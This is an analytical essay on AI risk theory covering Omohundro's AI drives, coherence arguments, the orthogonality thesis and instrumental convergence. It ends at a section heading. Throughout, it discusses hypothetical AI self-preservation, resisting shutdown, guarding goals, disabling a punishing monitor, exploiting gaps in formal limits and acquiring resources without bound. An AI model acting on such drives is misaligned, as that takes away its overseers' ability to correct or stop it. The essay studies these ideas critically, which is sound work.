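In a November 2007 talk, Omohundro briefly defended completeness. He said it was reasonable to require that an agent can compare all outcomes, because it may one day have to choose between any two of them. But in Thornley's example, a person who must choose between the egg and the album will pick one, perhaps arbitrarily, and that doesn't make her indifferent between them.

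One critic replied in the comments that "there are no coherence theorems" goes too far, and proved a small one. If an agent can name a price for any change between states of the world, and nobody can pump money out of it, then its preferences contain no cycles like the Memphis one. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that an agent without cycles may still not be an expected-utility maximiser. The critic agreed that naming a price for every change already assumes completeness, so their remaining disagreement was mostly over wording. A later post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, states the general claim more precisely and offers a proof that it is false.

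Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) is the most thorough defence of the link between exploitation and expected utility, and it offers an argument for each of the four conditions. But Gustafsson wanted to show what rationality requires, while Omohundro was predicting what machines will do. Thornley also points out that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three conditions assume completeness.

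Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, disagrees with Thornley about which condition lacks support. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), he suspects that the argument for completeness works after all if the aim is only to model behaviour, but says that nobody has a true money pump for continuity. The closest example is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, or a 1% risk, or a 0.1% risk, and so on without end. That may be odd, but the agent gets something it wants for its penny. Without support for both conditions, the theorem does not establish Omohundro's conclusion.

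#### Is exploitation worth avoiding?

Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that even if every departure from expected utility did create a weakness, an AI might reasonably leave some of them uncorrected. An agent that does not expect to meet a clever bookmaker, or that has a policy of not betting, loses little by holding some inconsistent beliefs and saves the effort of resolving them.

Bales develops the objection, arguing that someone can profit from an AI's circular preferences only if they know about them, want to exploit them and control the things the AI is willing to trade for. An AI that repaired every inconsistency would still be exposed to the more usual forms of exploitation, such as fraud, threats and trading by people who know the stock market better. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many of them decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences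 even when no member has any. For example, Alice and Bob might prefer plan X to Y, Bob and Carol Y to Z, and Carol and Alice Z to X. Presumably the boards lose little by this, or gain more from voting than they lose.

In a 2012 book chapter, Omohundro acknowledged that consistency can require a very large amount of computation. For an agent with S possible observations, A possible actions and N steps to plan, finding the best action by direct calculation takes roughly N × S^N × A^N operations. With only ten of each, that is 10^21 operations. He therefore turned to systems that are as rational as their computing power allows. The simplest always take the same action. As computing power increases, systems benefit from reacting to their surroundings, then from learning, then from planning, and eventually from redesigning themselves. He still thought that self-improvement would move AI systems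 towards full rationality as they gained resources.

This is more defensible than the 2008 version and close to what Bales accepts. Bales thinks that pressure to be competent will probably push AI systems towards behaving like expected-utility maximisers, mainly in situations that they often encounter and where someone might realistically exploit them. That prediction is much weaker than convergence on a single architecture.

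*AI prediction case study 5* suggests humans as possible counterexamples to Omohundro's argument, since they are intelligent and have goals but do not maximise expected utility and seldom work at becoming more rational. Omohundro could answer that humans are products of evolution and cannot rewrite their brains. This answer assumes that advanced AI will rewrite itself, which Bales thinks is unclear.

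#### Would it matter if one did?

Bales argues that even if an AI behaved exactly like an expected-utility maximiser, we could infer nothing from that alone about what it will do, because any behaviour fits some utility function. The traveller who goes round from Memphis to Chicago to New York might like Chicago best on Mondays, New York best on Tuesdays and Memphis best on Wednesdays, and so have wasted nothing. Similarly, a robot that lets people switch it off could be maximising a utility function that gives the highest score to doing so.

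We can predict that the chess robot will resist only if we know that its utility function counts something like games won in the future. Omohundro assumed this in his initial description of the robot and did not derive it from the theorem. For other AI systems, it needs a separate argument.

### What survives without the theorem

Much of Omohundro's argument holds without assuming that the robot maximizes expected utility. His 2016 restatement gave each drive a single sentence and did not mention expected utility. The chess robot still has a reason to stay switched on, gather resources, improve its algorithms and copy itself if it has a goal that its future actions can affect, some understanding of how to affect it, and no other goal that outweighs the benefit. An agent can meet these conditions without assigning a number to every possible outcome.

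The argument for goal preservation still works for a robot that only wants to win at chess. It is less clearly sound for an agent with several vague, conflicting goals, which may have no settled way to tell whether a change to them would be a loss. Without the theorem, Omohundro has no general argument that such an agent will combine its goals into one utility function and then defend it.

The loss of completeness matters particularly for the off switch. Imagine an agent that prefers winning ten games to winning five if it runs until evening, but has a preferential gap between any result of running until evening and any result of running until noon. If someone plans to switch it off at noon, it has no preference for staying on and so no clear reason to use resources to prevent the shutdown. Thornley has suggested that designers could use such gaps to build useful agents that do not resist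 shutdown. Whether anyone can train a system to have these preferences is a separate question, but Omohundro's argument from exploitation does not rule it out.

Omohundro's chess robot is also quite unlike an ordinary chess program, which evaluates moves on a board and cannot plan to protect itself because it has no representation of its power cable or the person holding it. The robot has to be able to model how its actions affect the wider world. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a critical blog post (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018), took Omohundro to be describing AI of the kind that already existed, though he said that the drives would appear once systems were "sufficiently powerful". He did not specify how powerful.

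### How he proposed to counteract the drives

In the 2012 chapter, Omohundro described the drives as economic. A system can act against them, but doing so sets back its own goal, so it will follow them unless something in its goals outweighs that loss. A robot that values good chess by any player would give up its existence for an equally devoted system that could make better use of its resources, as would the AI that Yudkowsky described in 2001. Normally, though, the robot would be surer of its own commitment than of any other system's.

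Omohundro thought that penalising the behaviour a drive leads to would do little to counteract the drive. If the robot started robbing people at cash machines, its designers could give it a very low score whenever it came within ten feet of one. But it would still have a use for money, so it might stand just over ten feet away and rob people there. If the designers forbade it to take things by force, it might hire someone to do it. They would have to list everything they didn't want the robot to do, which is much harder than describing what they do want.

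Omohundro proposed starting with deliberately limited systems. Such a system might be able to run only on one particular computer, for a fixed time and with a fixed supply of energy, and its designers would try to prove mathematically that it would stay within those limits. People could then use these systems to help design the next, more capable ones. He called this "Safe-AI Scaffolding", after the temporary frames that hold up a stone building until it can stand by itself. In the long run, he wanted AI systems to have goals that include human values and to be governed by laws that other AI systems could enforce, since humans would be too weak to enforce them.

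Omohundro acknowledged that a proof applies to a formal model of the computer, and that a system whose goals conflict with its limits has a reason to look for places where the real computer differs from the model. He thought it much better to build systems that want to obey their limits. But even such a system might not be clever enough to work out which actions obey them, so he also wanted it to have some built-in actions that its designers had already proved safe, such as turning itself off if anything is not as expected.

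## What exactly is the orthogonality thesis, and how was it defended?

Omohundro assumed that his chess robot could become extremely capable and still care only about chess. Many people doubt this, expecting that on the way to superintelligence the robot would see how little chess matters and start to care about something better. Bostrom defended the assumption in 2012, Armstrong defended it at greater length in 2013, and Yudkowsky later argued for a stronger claim under the same name.

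### Bostrom's wording

Bostrom described intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle go with nearly any final goal. He explained in a footnote that he meant logical possibility. It might still be very hard to give a superintelligence a particular goal, even for someone who knew how to build the intelligent part.

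"Nearly" allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal. A system also has a goal only if that goal guides what it does, so storing a description of the goal isn't enough. A thermostat with a copy of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights on an unused chip does not have human rights as its goal. Bostrom also pointed out that a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

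Apart from that case, the thesis does not cover how agents change over time. Even if a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is possible, it could soon turn into something else. Bostrom bases his view that it would keep wanting paperclips on the argument for goal preservation, which is part of the instrumental convergence thesis.

### If Hume was wrong

Suppose nobody can truly believe that kindness is good without becoming kind. A superintelligence that learned kindness is good would then become kind, whatever goal it started with. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), a blog post on Bostrom's book, calls this the "motivating belief objection".

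Hume's view that knowledge moves only those who already want something would block the objection. A machine that knew kindness was good, but had no wish to do good, would carry on as before. Some philosophers reject Hume's theory, however, so Bostrom described three ways in which the orthogonality thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong:

1. An agent might have standing desires so strong that they override whatever its beliefs move it to do.
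2. High intelligence might not bring the relevant beliefs with it. An agent could be superb at getting what it wants and never form a belief that motivates by itself.
3. Someone might be able to build an extremely intelligent system so alien that nothing in it plays the part of human beliefs and desires, and to build it so that it pursues any given goal.

The blog post's author thought that a committed moral realist, who believes in moral facts independent of anyone's opinion, would reject the appeal to overriding desires because they would say that moral beliefs override everything else. He found the point about missing beliefs harder to rebut. A paperclip maximiser needs true beliefs about steel and power stations, but it is less obvious that it needs true beliefs about right and wrong. He found the alien system hard to imagine, partly because it is unclear what would count as an equivalent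 of a belief or a desire.

### The man who ignores future Tuesdays

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares a great deal about how pleasant his future will be, except that he never cares what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday arrives, he minds pain as much as anyone. Suppose that on Sunday he must book a dental operation for either Tuesday without an anaesthetic or Wednesday with one. He chooses Tuesday, knowing exactly how much it will hurt.

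Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom's argument holds either way, as long as the man could still be intelligent. He might be an excellent planner who pays the dentist in advance because he can predict that he will want to cancel on Tuesday morning.

Bostrom's claim is only about intelligence, so it is compatible with the view that no fully rational agent would devote itself to paperclips. He likewise argued that even if some moral facts would motivate anyone who fully understood them, an agent might be extremely good at prediction and planning yet lack the faculty needed to fully understand those facts.

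But Bostrom showed only that the thesis could still be true if an agent can lack this faculty without planning worse, not that an agent can. Much of his defence similarly describes ways the thesis could be true whatever the philosophers decide. His positive case was little more than the observation that a search for good plans can serve any goal.

### Armstrong's three steps

Armstrong tried to make a positive case for the thesis. He began with scientists, who are stereotypically very intelligent but have varied enormously in character. Darwin was humane, Newton was vindictive, and the mathematician Ted Kaczynski became a murderer. Armstrong took this only as a hint, since human examples can't establish what other minds would be like.

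Stuart Armstrong conceded that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. He excluded goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient. He also excluded goals too complicated for an agent to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down or twenty years to check. Because anyone can make a clever agent stupider, he had to defend the thesis only for highly intelligent agents. He therefore argued that such agents can exist with more or less any other goal.

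#### Could such agents exist at all?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that collects as much reward as possible. It works the same way whatever the reward is for, so in theory it could pursue any measurable goal. No computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong needed a way to get from it to a machine that could exist in our universe. He imagined an agent with AIXI's abilities and some goal G trying to design a physically possible AI that would achieve G. The best design it could find would be the machine he needed.

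A sceptic can answer that the best design might still be rather stupid. If goal G really did cripple every physically possible mind, even a perfect designer would have to settle for a crippled one. Armstrong's response was to spell out what the sceptic has to believe. His list includes the following claims, all of which must be true of at least one goal G:

- No efficient real-world algorithm with goal G can exist.
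- A designer who had goal G, and as much intelligence, time and material as it liked, would fail to make one.
- A human society that badly wanted to make one would fail, even with a million years to do it in.
- A rich human society that badly wanted to achieve G could not achieve it.
- No course of reward-based training, and no evolutionary pressure, could produce an efficient agent with goal G.

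Armstrong said that the later claims all follow from the first, so they add no independent evidence against it. He included them to show how much the sceptic is claiming. He found it especially hard to believe that the rich society would fail, and for paperclips he is surely right, because a country that wanted enormous numbers of them would get them.

The people in that country would probably be making paperclips for some further reason, though, such as money or fear. Their success would show that the task is manageable, but not that a mind could want paperclips for their own sake and be just as clever. AIXI doesn't quite show this either. As Arbital notes, AIXI-tl, a cut-down version that a computer could in theory run, can care only about its own input, such as a reward signal. If it receives a reward for each paperclip, it wants the reward rather than the paperclips.

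#### Could people build them at human level?

Armstrong next assumed that people can build an AI about as capable as a human. He argued that they could give it at least any goal that some human has had, for instance by making a detailed digital copy of that person's brain. Human goals range from those of saints to those of serial killers. Designers could then make the copy's goals more extreme, for example by rewarding a copied saint for ever more saintly behaviour.

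To extend the argument to stranger goals, Armstrong used the fact that people's instrumental goals vary far more than their final goals. Nobody is born wanting to fill in forms or press buttons in a particular order, but someone with a gun to his head will do either with great care, and the gun does not change how intelligent he is. Armstrong proposed building a similar threat into the AI. One part would be an ordinary human-level mind that wants above all to survive. The other would be a simple monitor that measures progress towards goal G and punishes or erases the first part if there isn't enough. The system as a whole would then pursue G. In a gentler version, the monitor acts like an employer and pays the first part in some internal currency.

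The obvious weakness is that the threatened part would gain by disabling the monitor. Armstrong suggested that if this part were anything like a human, it would soon adopt the monitor's goal as its own, as hostages sometimes side with their captors. Even if that is true of people, it is a guess that machines would do the same. He also proposed other methods, such as an "anti-agent" whose only goal is to frustrate another agent's plans, or a merger of two agents with different goals. He concluded that one could almost certainly build a human-level AI with any goal that humans can understand.

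#### Could people build superintelligent ones?

Armstrong thought the thesis looked most vulnerable to the objection that the process used to reach superintelligence might lead to only some of the possible goals. People will reach it by some process, such as an AI improving itself many times, rather than by choosing from all possible minds.

He distinguished two views an opponent might hold. "Incompleteness" is the view that there are large categories of goals that no superintelligence designed by humans could have. "Convergence" is the much stronger view that all such superintelligences would end up with one of a small set of goals, smaller than the range humans have now. Incompleteness would be enough to refute him, but most opponents argue for convergence.

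He thought much of convergence's appeal came from its wording. The claim that all rational beings would come to follow the same morality sounds plausible, but it sounds ridiculous when reworded to say that all extremely efficient algorithms would end up performing the same task. He quoted an online commenter who wondered how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry.

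In his main argument, Armstrong imagined an AI with goal G that is designing its successor and suspects that very intelligent systems drift towards morality. The AI has a strong reason to prevent the drift, because a successor with a different goal would not achieve G. Anyone who believes that very intelligent systems converge on similar goals must therefore claim that such attempts fail for the vast majority of goals, even when the builder knows about the danger and does everything possible to avoid it. Armstrong also asked why errors in building AIs should make their goals more alike, when one would expect accidents to make them more varied.

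He admitted that the argument is weaker against incompleteness. It might be impossible to build an agent with some kinds of goal, even though such an agent could exist in theory.

He then offered several ways round any barrier:

- **An oracle.** Suppose people could build a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the world. They could attach it to a human-level AI with goal G, which would ask what each possible action would lead to and take the best one. The pair would be a superintelligent agent with goal G.
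- **A committee.** A large group of human-level AIs devoted to G could check everything that a superintelligence did. Armstrong accepted that this fails if the superintelligence is clever enough to fool them all.
- **A broken promise.** An AI that loves humanity might agree to work towards G for one day in return for something very good afterwards. Its owners could switch it off that evening without paying, and start a fresh copy the next morning.

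The broken promise may not work on a superintelligence, which could presumably guess what happened to the previous copy. Armstrong called it one of the tricks that might or might not succeed. The oracle argument is better because any superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its actions, and it would be odd if that ability were available for some goals but not others.

Armstrong's case is strong as a defence of what is possible, because only one of his methods has to work for each goal. For the AI systems people could build, he claimed only to have made this possibility more likely, not to have proved it. Most of his methods also require someone to deliberately try to build an AI with a particular goal, so they are little help in predicting which goals an AI would have if its makers wanted a helpful one and made a mistake.

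### Yudkowsky's weak and strong forms

The Arbital entry, which Yudkowsky wrote with other editors, imagines aliens who pay a million dollars per paperclip. He used this thought experiment to separate two claims. The weak form is that some possible agent makes lots of paperclips because it wants them, since people could work out how to make them. The strong form adds that this agent need not be inefficient, twisted or blind to anything. An equally capable agent that wanted paperclips could make at least as many as humans could make for the aliens' money.

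One could accept the weak form and reject the strong one. Perhaps a paperclip maximiser can exist only if a mental block stops it from noticing how pointless paperclips are, and perhaps the block also makes it worse at science. A superintelligence working for the aliens' money would need no such block and would outperform the maximiser. In that case the paperclip maximiser would be possible, but its goal would make it less intelligent.

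In the strong form, Yudkowsky claims that wanting something for its own sake adds no difficulty beyond that of the task itself. The task can still be hard or even impossible. If the aliens paid people to make the number of apples on a table both odd and even, nobody could earn the money. Yudkowsky said the strong form would be false if paperclip maximisers turned out to have special trouble making sure that they went on wanting paperclips, while agents devoted to the welfare of all thinking beings had no such trouble keeping their own goal.

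#### Is wanting paperclips like believing that 2 + 2 = 5?

Yudkowsky considered whether his arguments prove too much. The space of possible minds is so large that it presumably includes some that believe 2 + 2 = 5, but nobody would expect those minds to be good engineers. A sceptic may likewise doubt that minds that want only paperclips would be good engineers.

He answers that the false belief, unlike the strange preference, makes the agent's predictions worse. An engineer who thinks that 2 + 2 = 5 will order the wrong number of bolts, but one who wants paperclips can still order the right number, because how many paperclips a plan will produce is a purely factual question. The agent also has a reason to study physics, even if it isn't curious, because physics will help it make paperclips later. This seems to me the best argument for the strong form, though it assumes that a mind's preferences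 can be changed without disturbing the parts that make predictions.

Yudkowsky also pointed to mathematical descriptions of agents that can reason about themselves and keep their goals stable, all of which leave the choice of goal open. These agents are far from practical. In early 2017, the latest of them needed computing time that grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the statements it considered. If that means 2^(2^n) steps for a statement of size n, the number of steps for a statement of size 10 has 309 digits. Such agents support the weak form of the thesis. As for practical versions, Yudkowsky could say only that he knew of no reason why they should exist for kind goals but not for making paperclips.

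#### Christiano's doubts

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments on the Arbital entry that the evidence from unlimited computing power has no bearing on efficiency. Yudkowsky was about 99% confident in orthogonality, which he proposed to count as true if a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95% as efficient a thinker as any other agent with the same resources. Christiano thought 99% was too high even if the required efficiency were only 50%, though he would still have called the claim very likely.

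Christiano gave some examples of how orthogonality could fail. A large system may need constant effort to stop parts of itself from spreading at the expense of its overall goal, and a system whose only goal is to spread could avoid that effort. Or a complicated goal may take up more room than a simple one wherever the system has to consult it. In both cases, agents with complicated human values are more likely to be at a disadvantage than paperclip maximisers. Christiano therefore thought most plausible failures of orthogonality would be bad news.

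He then estimated how much being less efficient would matter. Suppose two projects compete, the more productive one wins everything, and the productivity of each varies at random, typically by a factor of two in either direction. A project that is 5% less efficient than its rival then wins about 48% of the time instead of 50%. He called such a loss "regrettable but far from catastrophic". The handicap matters more if there are many competitors, or if the random variation averages out over a long contest.

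### Three claims under one name

By this point "the orthogonality thesis" can mean at least three things. It can be a claim about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, how hard they are to build, or how likely they are to be built. Printing illustrates the difference. A press can print any text, including random letters, and a page of random letters costs no more to print than a page of a novel. But bookshops aren't full of random letters, even though nearly every possible page is gibberish, because publishers choose what to print.

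| Version | What it claims about AI | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal | A proof that some large class of goals rules out high intelligence |
| No extra cost | An agent with a given goal is no harder to have than the goal is to compute and pursue | Evidence that some goals make an agent reason worse, or are harder to keep |
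| Likelihood | The AI systems people actually build could easily end up with almost any goal | Evidence that developers' methods reliably produce a narrow range of goals |

*The Obliqueness Thesis*, an online essay, calls the possibility version "Weak Orthogonality" and the no-extra-difficulty version "Strong Orthogonality". It contrasts both with a "Diagonality Thesis", the view that final goals tend to converge to a single point as intelligence increases.

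The possibility version is worth defending because some people deny it. Armstrong cited work that starts from the idea that every agent must respect the freedom and well-being of all other agents or else be inconsistent. If that were right, nobody would need to worry about a superintelligence's goals. But the possibility version gives almost no information about what those goals will be. The no-extra-cost version also implies that neither cruelty nor kindness would hinder a machine, but it doesn't give the probability of either. Estimating that requires facts about how people make AI systems, including whether training tends to produce bad goals.

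Bostrom described two ways of predicting a superintelligence's goals from its origins. If its designers are competent, it will probably have the goal they chose. If it began as a digital copy of a person's brain, it may have inherited that person's motives. Both would tie an AI's goals to those of people without contradicting the thesis.

### Where the versions get mixed up

A commenter on the Arbital entry complained that people defend a "true-but-useless" version of orthogonality and then rely on a "useful-but-implausible" one, perhaps without noticing the switch. The complaint is fair for some of the best-known texts, mostly because of a few loose phrases.

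The word "orthogonal" causes some of the confusion, since in statistics it often means "uncorrelated". Bostrom defined his thesis in terms of what could exist "in principle", but two pages later he referred to "the independence of intelligence and final goals". If two things are statistically independent, knowing one doesn't help you predict the other. None of his arguments shows this about intelligence and goals in real AI systems. Just before introducing the thesis, he made a separate engineering claim that an AI with a simple goal "would be easier to create" than one with human values.

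Armstrong first said that agents with nearly any goal "can exist", and later that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's goals. He called the later version a weaker thesis, and he seems to have meant that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible. But a reader could easily take it to mean that all combinations are about equally likely. He was more careful elsewhere, and expected the first AI developers to aim at a narrow range of goals.

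In 2016 the economist Bryan Caplan objected to a short version of Yudkowsky's case for worrying about AI. That version began with the premise that AIs are "not automatically nice" and concluded that advanced AI "by default does things we regard as harmful". Caplan accepted the premise but called it a flimsy reason to worry, since no creature is automatically nice. He said Yudkowsky needed a different premise, that AIs have "a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice". He found this plausible, though only because governments would build such systems on purpose.

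Yudkowsky's other premises, including instrumental convergence, explain why a paperclip maximiser would be harmful, but not why anyone should expect an AI with a goal like that. In his reply to Caplan, he agreed that "only probabilities matter" and asked whether Caplan thought such AIs were improbable unless governments made them deliberately. That is the right question, but we can't answer it with the orthogonality thesis.

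The same ambiguity appears in recent papers. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) states the thesis as the claim that intelligence and final goals are "largely independent". *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) first describes them as "logically independent", then warns that orthogonality "bites hardest" for superintelligence. A claim about logical possibility applies equally at every level of intelligence, though a more intelligent machine could do more damage if its goal were bad.

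Critics also confuse the versions. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) grants that an intelligent agent could "in theory" pursue any goal, but rejects the thesis on the grounds that separating intelligence from values in this way is unrealistic. *The Orthogonality Thesis Is Not Obviously True* quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who rejects what he calls the "practical version" because he thinks accepting it would mean giving up on education as a way to make people morally better. But education might well improve people, most of whom already have some sympathy for others, even if a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is possible.

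Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, states the thesis more carefully, taking it to mean only that training a very capable AI "doesn't guarantee" that it will have any particular final goal. To argue from this to a serious risk, he adds the separate premise that it is hard to give an AI the values one wants, or at least hard to be confident of having done so before releasing it. He says he is not sure that aligning AI will be so hard.

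## What exactly is the instrumental convergence thesis, and where does it stop?

Bostrom thought that even if a superintelligence could have almost any final goal, people could predict part of its behaviour without knowing that goal, because many different goals give an agent the same reasons to do certain things. He expected these predictions to work best for very intelligent agents, since they are the most likely to notice those reasons.

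His instrumental convergence thesis makes two claims about what he called instrumental values, which are things worth having as a means to something else. The first is that attaining some of these values would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations. The second, which he inferred from the first, is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, treats the second as a separate claim that needs its own defence, since pursuing these values may require an agent to sacrifice other things it cares about.

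Bostrom introduced the thesis by describing instrumental goals that "almost any intelligent agent" would probably pursue. His formal statement is weaker, referring only to "many intelligent agents", and it mentions situations as well as goals. The situations matter because many of his exceptions depend on the agent's circumstances, such as whether it has rivals or can get good advice.

The phrase about raising an agent's chances fits some goals better than others. An agent that aims to make exactly 32 paperclips either succeeds or fails, so its chance of success can be raised. A paperclip maximiser could always have made one more, so the number of paperclips it can expect to make is a more useful measure. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal.

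### What Bostrom changed in Omohundro's account

Bostrom credited Omohundro with the underlying idea, but said his own treatment differed in some substantial ways. He dropped the word "drive", which suggests an inner urge.

Bostrom also relied much less on the expected utility theorem, which Omohundro had used to argue that powerful AI systems would become expected-utility maximisers. He gave each instrumental value its own short argument, and most of these require only that an agent has a goal and can plan. The objections to Omohundro's use of the theorem therefore weaken Bostrom's version much less.

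### Self-preservation

Suppose an agent has a goal that extends into the future. If the agent still exists later, it can often act then to make success more likely, so it has a reason to survive.

An agent has this reason to survive only if its goal extends far enough into the future and its later help would make a difference. A program whose only goal is to give the best possible answer within the next minute gains nothing by existing tomorrow. Bostrom claimed only that agents would care about their survival "to some degree" under a fairly wide range of conditions, so an agent may have a reason to survive but a stronger reason to do something that will destroy it.

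### Goal-content integrity

An agent is more likely to work towards its present final goal in the future if it still has that goal, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from changing it. The argument does not apply to instrumental goals, which an intelligent agent will change whenever it learns of a better means.

Bostrom considered this value more fundamental than survival, at least for software. Most people would rank survival higher because they usually value it for its own sake. A program can move to another computer or make an exact copy of itself. Advanced programs might also exchange memories, download skills and redesign their own personalities, until it was unclear where one individual ended and another began. Bostrom suggested that it might then make more sense to tell them apart by their final goals than by their bodies or memories.

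A paperclip-making program should prefer being deleted and replaced by a copy of itself over continuing to run with the goal of making staples. Similarly, the AI that Yudkowsky described in 2001 would accept an equally good successor.

#### Why an agent might change its goals anyway

Bostrom listed four kinds of situation in which an agent might deliberately change its final goals:

- **Social signalling.** Other agents may refuse to make a deal with an agent they do not trust. It could win their trust by adopting the final goal of keeping its promises and letting them verify the change.
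- **Social preferences.** Others may care what goals the agent has, and it may have a reason to please or frustrate them.
- **Preferences about its own goals.** An agent might want to become the kind of agent that is moved by compassion.
- **Storage costs.** Part of a goal may take up a lot of memory and be very unlikely ever to affect a decision, so the agent may delete it.

Omohundro's three exceptions were similar, but Bostrom's list makes them look less exotic. One of Bostrom's examples is a person who decides to have a child, expecting to come to love it for its own sake, though she may not particularly like children now.

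The signalling case could matter a great deal if there are many powerful AI systems. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an AI that promises to reward Alice if she treats it well. Suppose that good treatment gains the AI 100 paperclips and giving the reward loses it 30. Once Alice has treated it well, an AI that cares only about paperclips will break its promise to save the 30 paperclips. If Alice foresees this, she will not cooperate, and the AI gains nothing. If the AI first gives itself a strong aversion to breaking promises, and Alice can see that it has done so, she cooperates and the AI ends up 70 paperclips ahead, so the change serves its original goal.

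How much an AI would change its own goals depends on its rivals. Miller and colleagues expect an AI that is much more powerful than everyone else to leave its goals alone. An AI that faces a few agents strong enough to threaten it will probably make some changes. If an AI has many equals and would not survive falling slightly behind them, they expect it to give up almost all of its original goal in favour of whatever helps it compete.

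They present these cases as violations of the orthogonality thesis, but they accept that more or less any combination of intelligence and goals remains possible in some environment, which is all Bostrom's thesis requires. The examples are better evidence against goal-content integrity, the claim that agents will try to keep their current goals.

Philosophers also disagree about the basic argument. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines an agent with randomly selected desires and finds that instrumental rationality favours choices that preserve those desires.

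### Cognitive enhancement

An agent that reasons better will usually make better decisions, so it has a reason to become more intelligent and to gather information. The value of a piece of information is how much it improves the result the agent can expect from its decision.

Suppose an agent can run one of two machines for a day. One would make 1,000 paperclips and the other 400, but the agent does not know which is which. If it picks at random, it can expect 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 400 = 700 paperclips. If it finds out first, it can expect 1,000. The information is worth 300 paperclips, so the agent should inspect the machines if doing so means losing fewer than 300. Learning the machines' serial numbers is worth nothing if they would not affect its choice.

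In this simple model, information never has a negative value, because the agent can always ignore it. Bostrom warned that the model leaves out agents that care about knowledge for its own sake, and situations in which others can tell what an agent knows. For example, a bank clerk may be safer if she does not know the combination to the safe, provided the robbers can tell that she does not.

An agent may not want to become more intelligent if the improvement takes too much time, effort or storage, or if it can rely on expert advice. It might also have a final goal that involves not knowing certain facts. Bostrom's example from nature is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock and attaches itself permanently. Once attached, it has less need to process information and digests part of its own brain.

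He thought that a rational agent would value cognitive enhancement very highly in at least one special case, when it has fairly unbounded goals and a chance to become the first superintelligence. Becoming the first might let the agent shape the whole future according to its preferences, so a small improvement in its reasoning could make an enormous difference to how well it achieved its goals.

### Technological perfection

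Better technology lets an agent produce more of what it values from the same materials and energy. A software agent might seek algorithms that run faster on its present hardware, and an agent that builds things might seek stronger materials or more reliable tools. The agent has to weigh these benefits against the time and resources needed to obtain the technology, learn to use it and make it work with what it already has.

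A more efficient technology can still be bad for a particular agent. Mechanised looms made textile production more efficient, but the English handloom weavers known as Luddites expected the looms to make their skills worthless. Bostrom thought the weavers may have had good instrumental reasons to oppose the looms. "Better technology" therefore has to mean better for the agent, given its goals and its place in society. This makes the claim more accurate but less informative, because predicting which technologies an agent will want requires knowing something about that agent.

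Bostrom thought the prediction was firmer for a superintelligent singleton, since nobody could use a new technology against it. He expected it to want spacecraft that can repair and copy themselves, and very precise manufacturing. Even so, he gave several reasons why it might leave a technology undeveloped:

- It might foresee no use for the technology, or find the cost too high.
- One of its final goals might rule out that line of research.
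- It might have made a binding commitment not to develop it.
- It might fear for its own stability. A world government, for instance, might not want to make rebellion easier.

A singleton would also lack one of the main reasons states have for developing weapons, which is that their rivals may develop them first.

### Resource acquisition

People usually try to acquire far more than they need to live, much of it to gain status, friends and influence. One might therefore expect that a superintelligence with no society to impress would stop acquiring resources once it had enough computing power to run its own mind.

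Bostrom rejected this. With advanced technology, an agent could turn matter and energy into almost anything useful to it, including computers, spare copies of itself and defences. Getting more resources would also become much easier. Once an agent could build a spacecraft that copies itself from the material it finds, one successful launch could eventually bring the agent a large part of the observable universe, assuming no other intelligent life was there.

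Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant resources to protect the planet and work out better plans for it. Each additional resource might help less than the last, but Bostrom thought the agent could still have reason to continue if resources also kept getting easier to acquire.

#### The agent that wants only 32 paperclips

Bostrom argued that even a modest goal can give an agent reason to gather resources without limit. His example is an expected-utility maximiser whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it still cannot be completely certain that it counted correctly or that every paperclip meets the specification.

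Suppose the agent scores 1 if it has succeeded and 0 if it has not, and begins with a 1% chance that something is wrong. Each check finds and corrects 90% of any remaining faults.

| Checks made | Chance of a remaining fault | Expected score | Gain from the latest check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.99 | – |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.9999 | 0.0009 |
| 3 | 0.001% | 0.99999 | 0.00009 |

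The gain from each further check shrinks but never reaches zero. If checking has no downside and the agent has nothing better to do, it will keep checking, and will keep acquiring resources if it needs them for further checks. *Superintelligence 12*, a post summarising a chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book, applies the same argument to making ten paperclips, comparing further checks with doing nothing.

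A small penalty for each check changes the result. If each check takes 0.0005 off the agent's score, the first two still raise its expected score, but a third would lower it, so the agent stops after two. Risk has the same effect. After two checks, the agent can improve its expected score by at most 0.0001. Seizing a power station for more testing, with a 1% chance that someone destroys the paperclips in response, would lower the expected score by about a hundred times that amount.

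Bostrom stated this condition himself, writing that the agent could pursue unlimited resources "if there were no relevant cost". The example shows that a limited goal does not by itself make an agent stop acquiring resources, but not that such an agent would take serious risks to get more of them.

#### The agent that discounts the future

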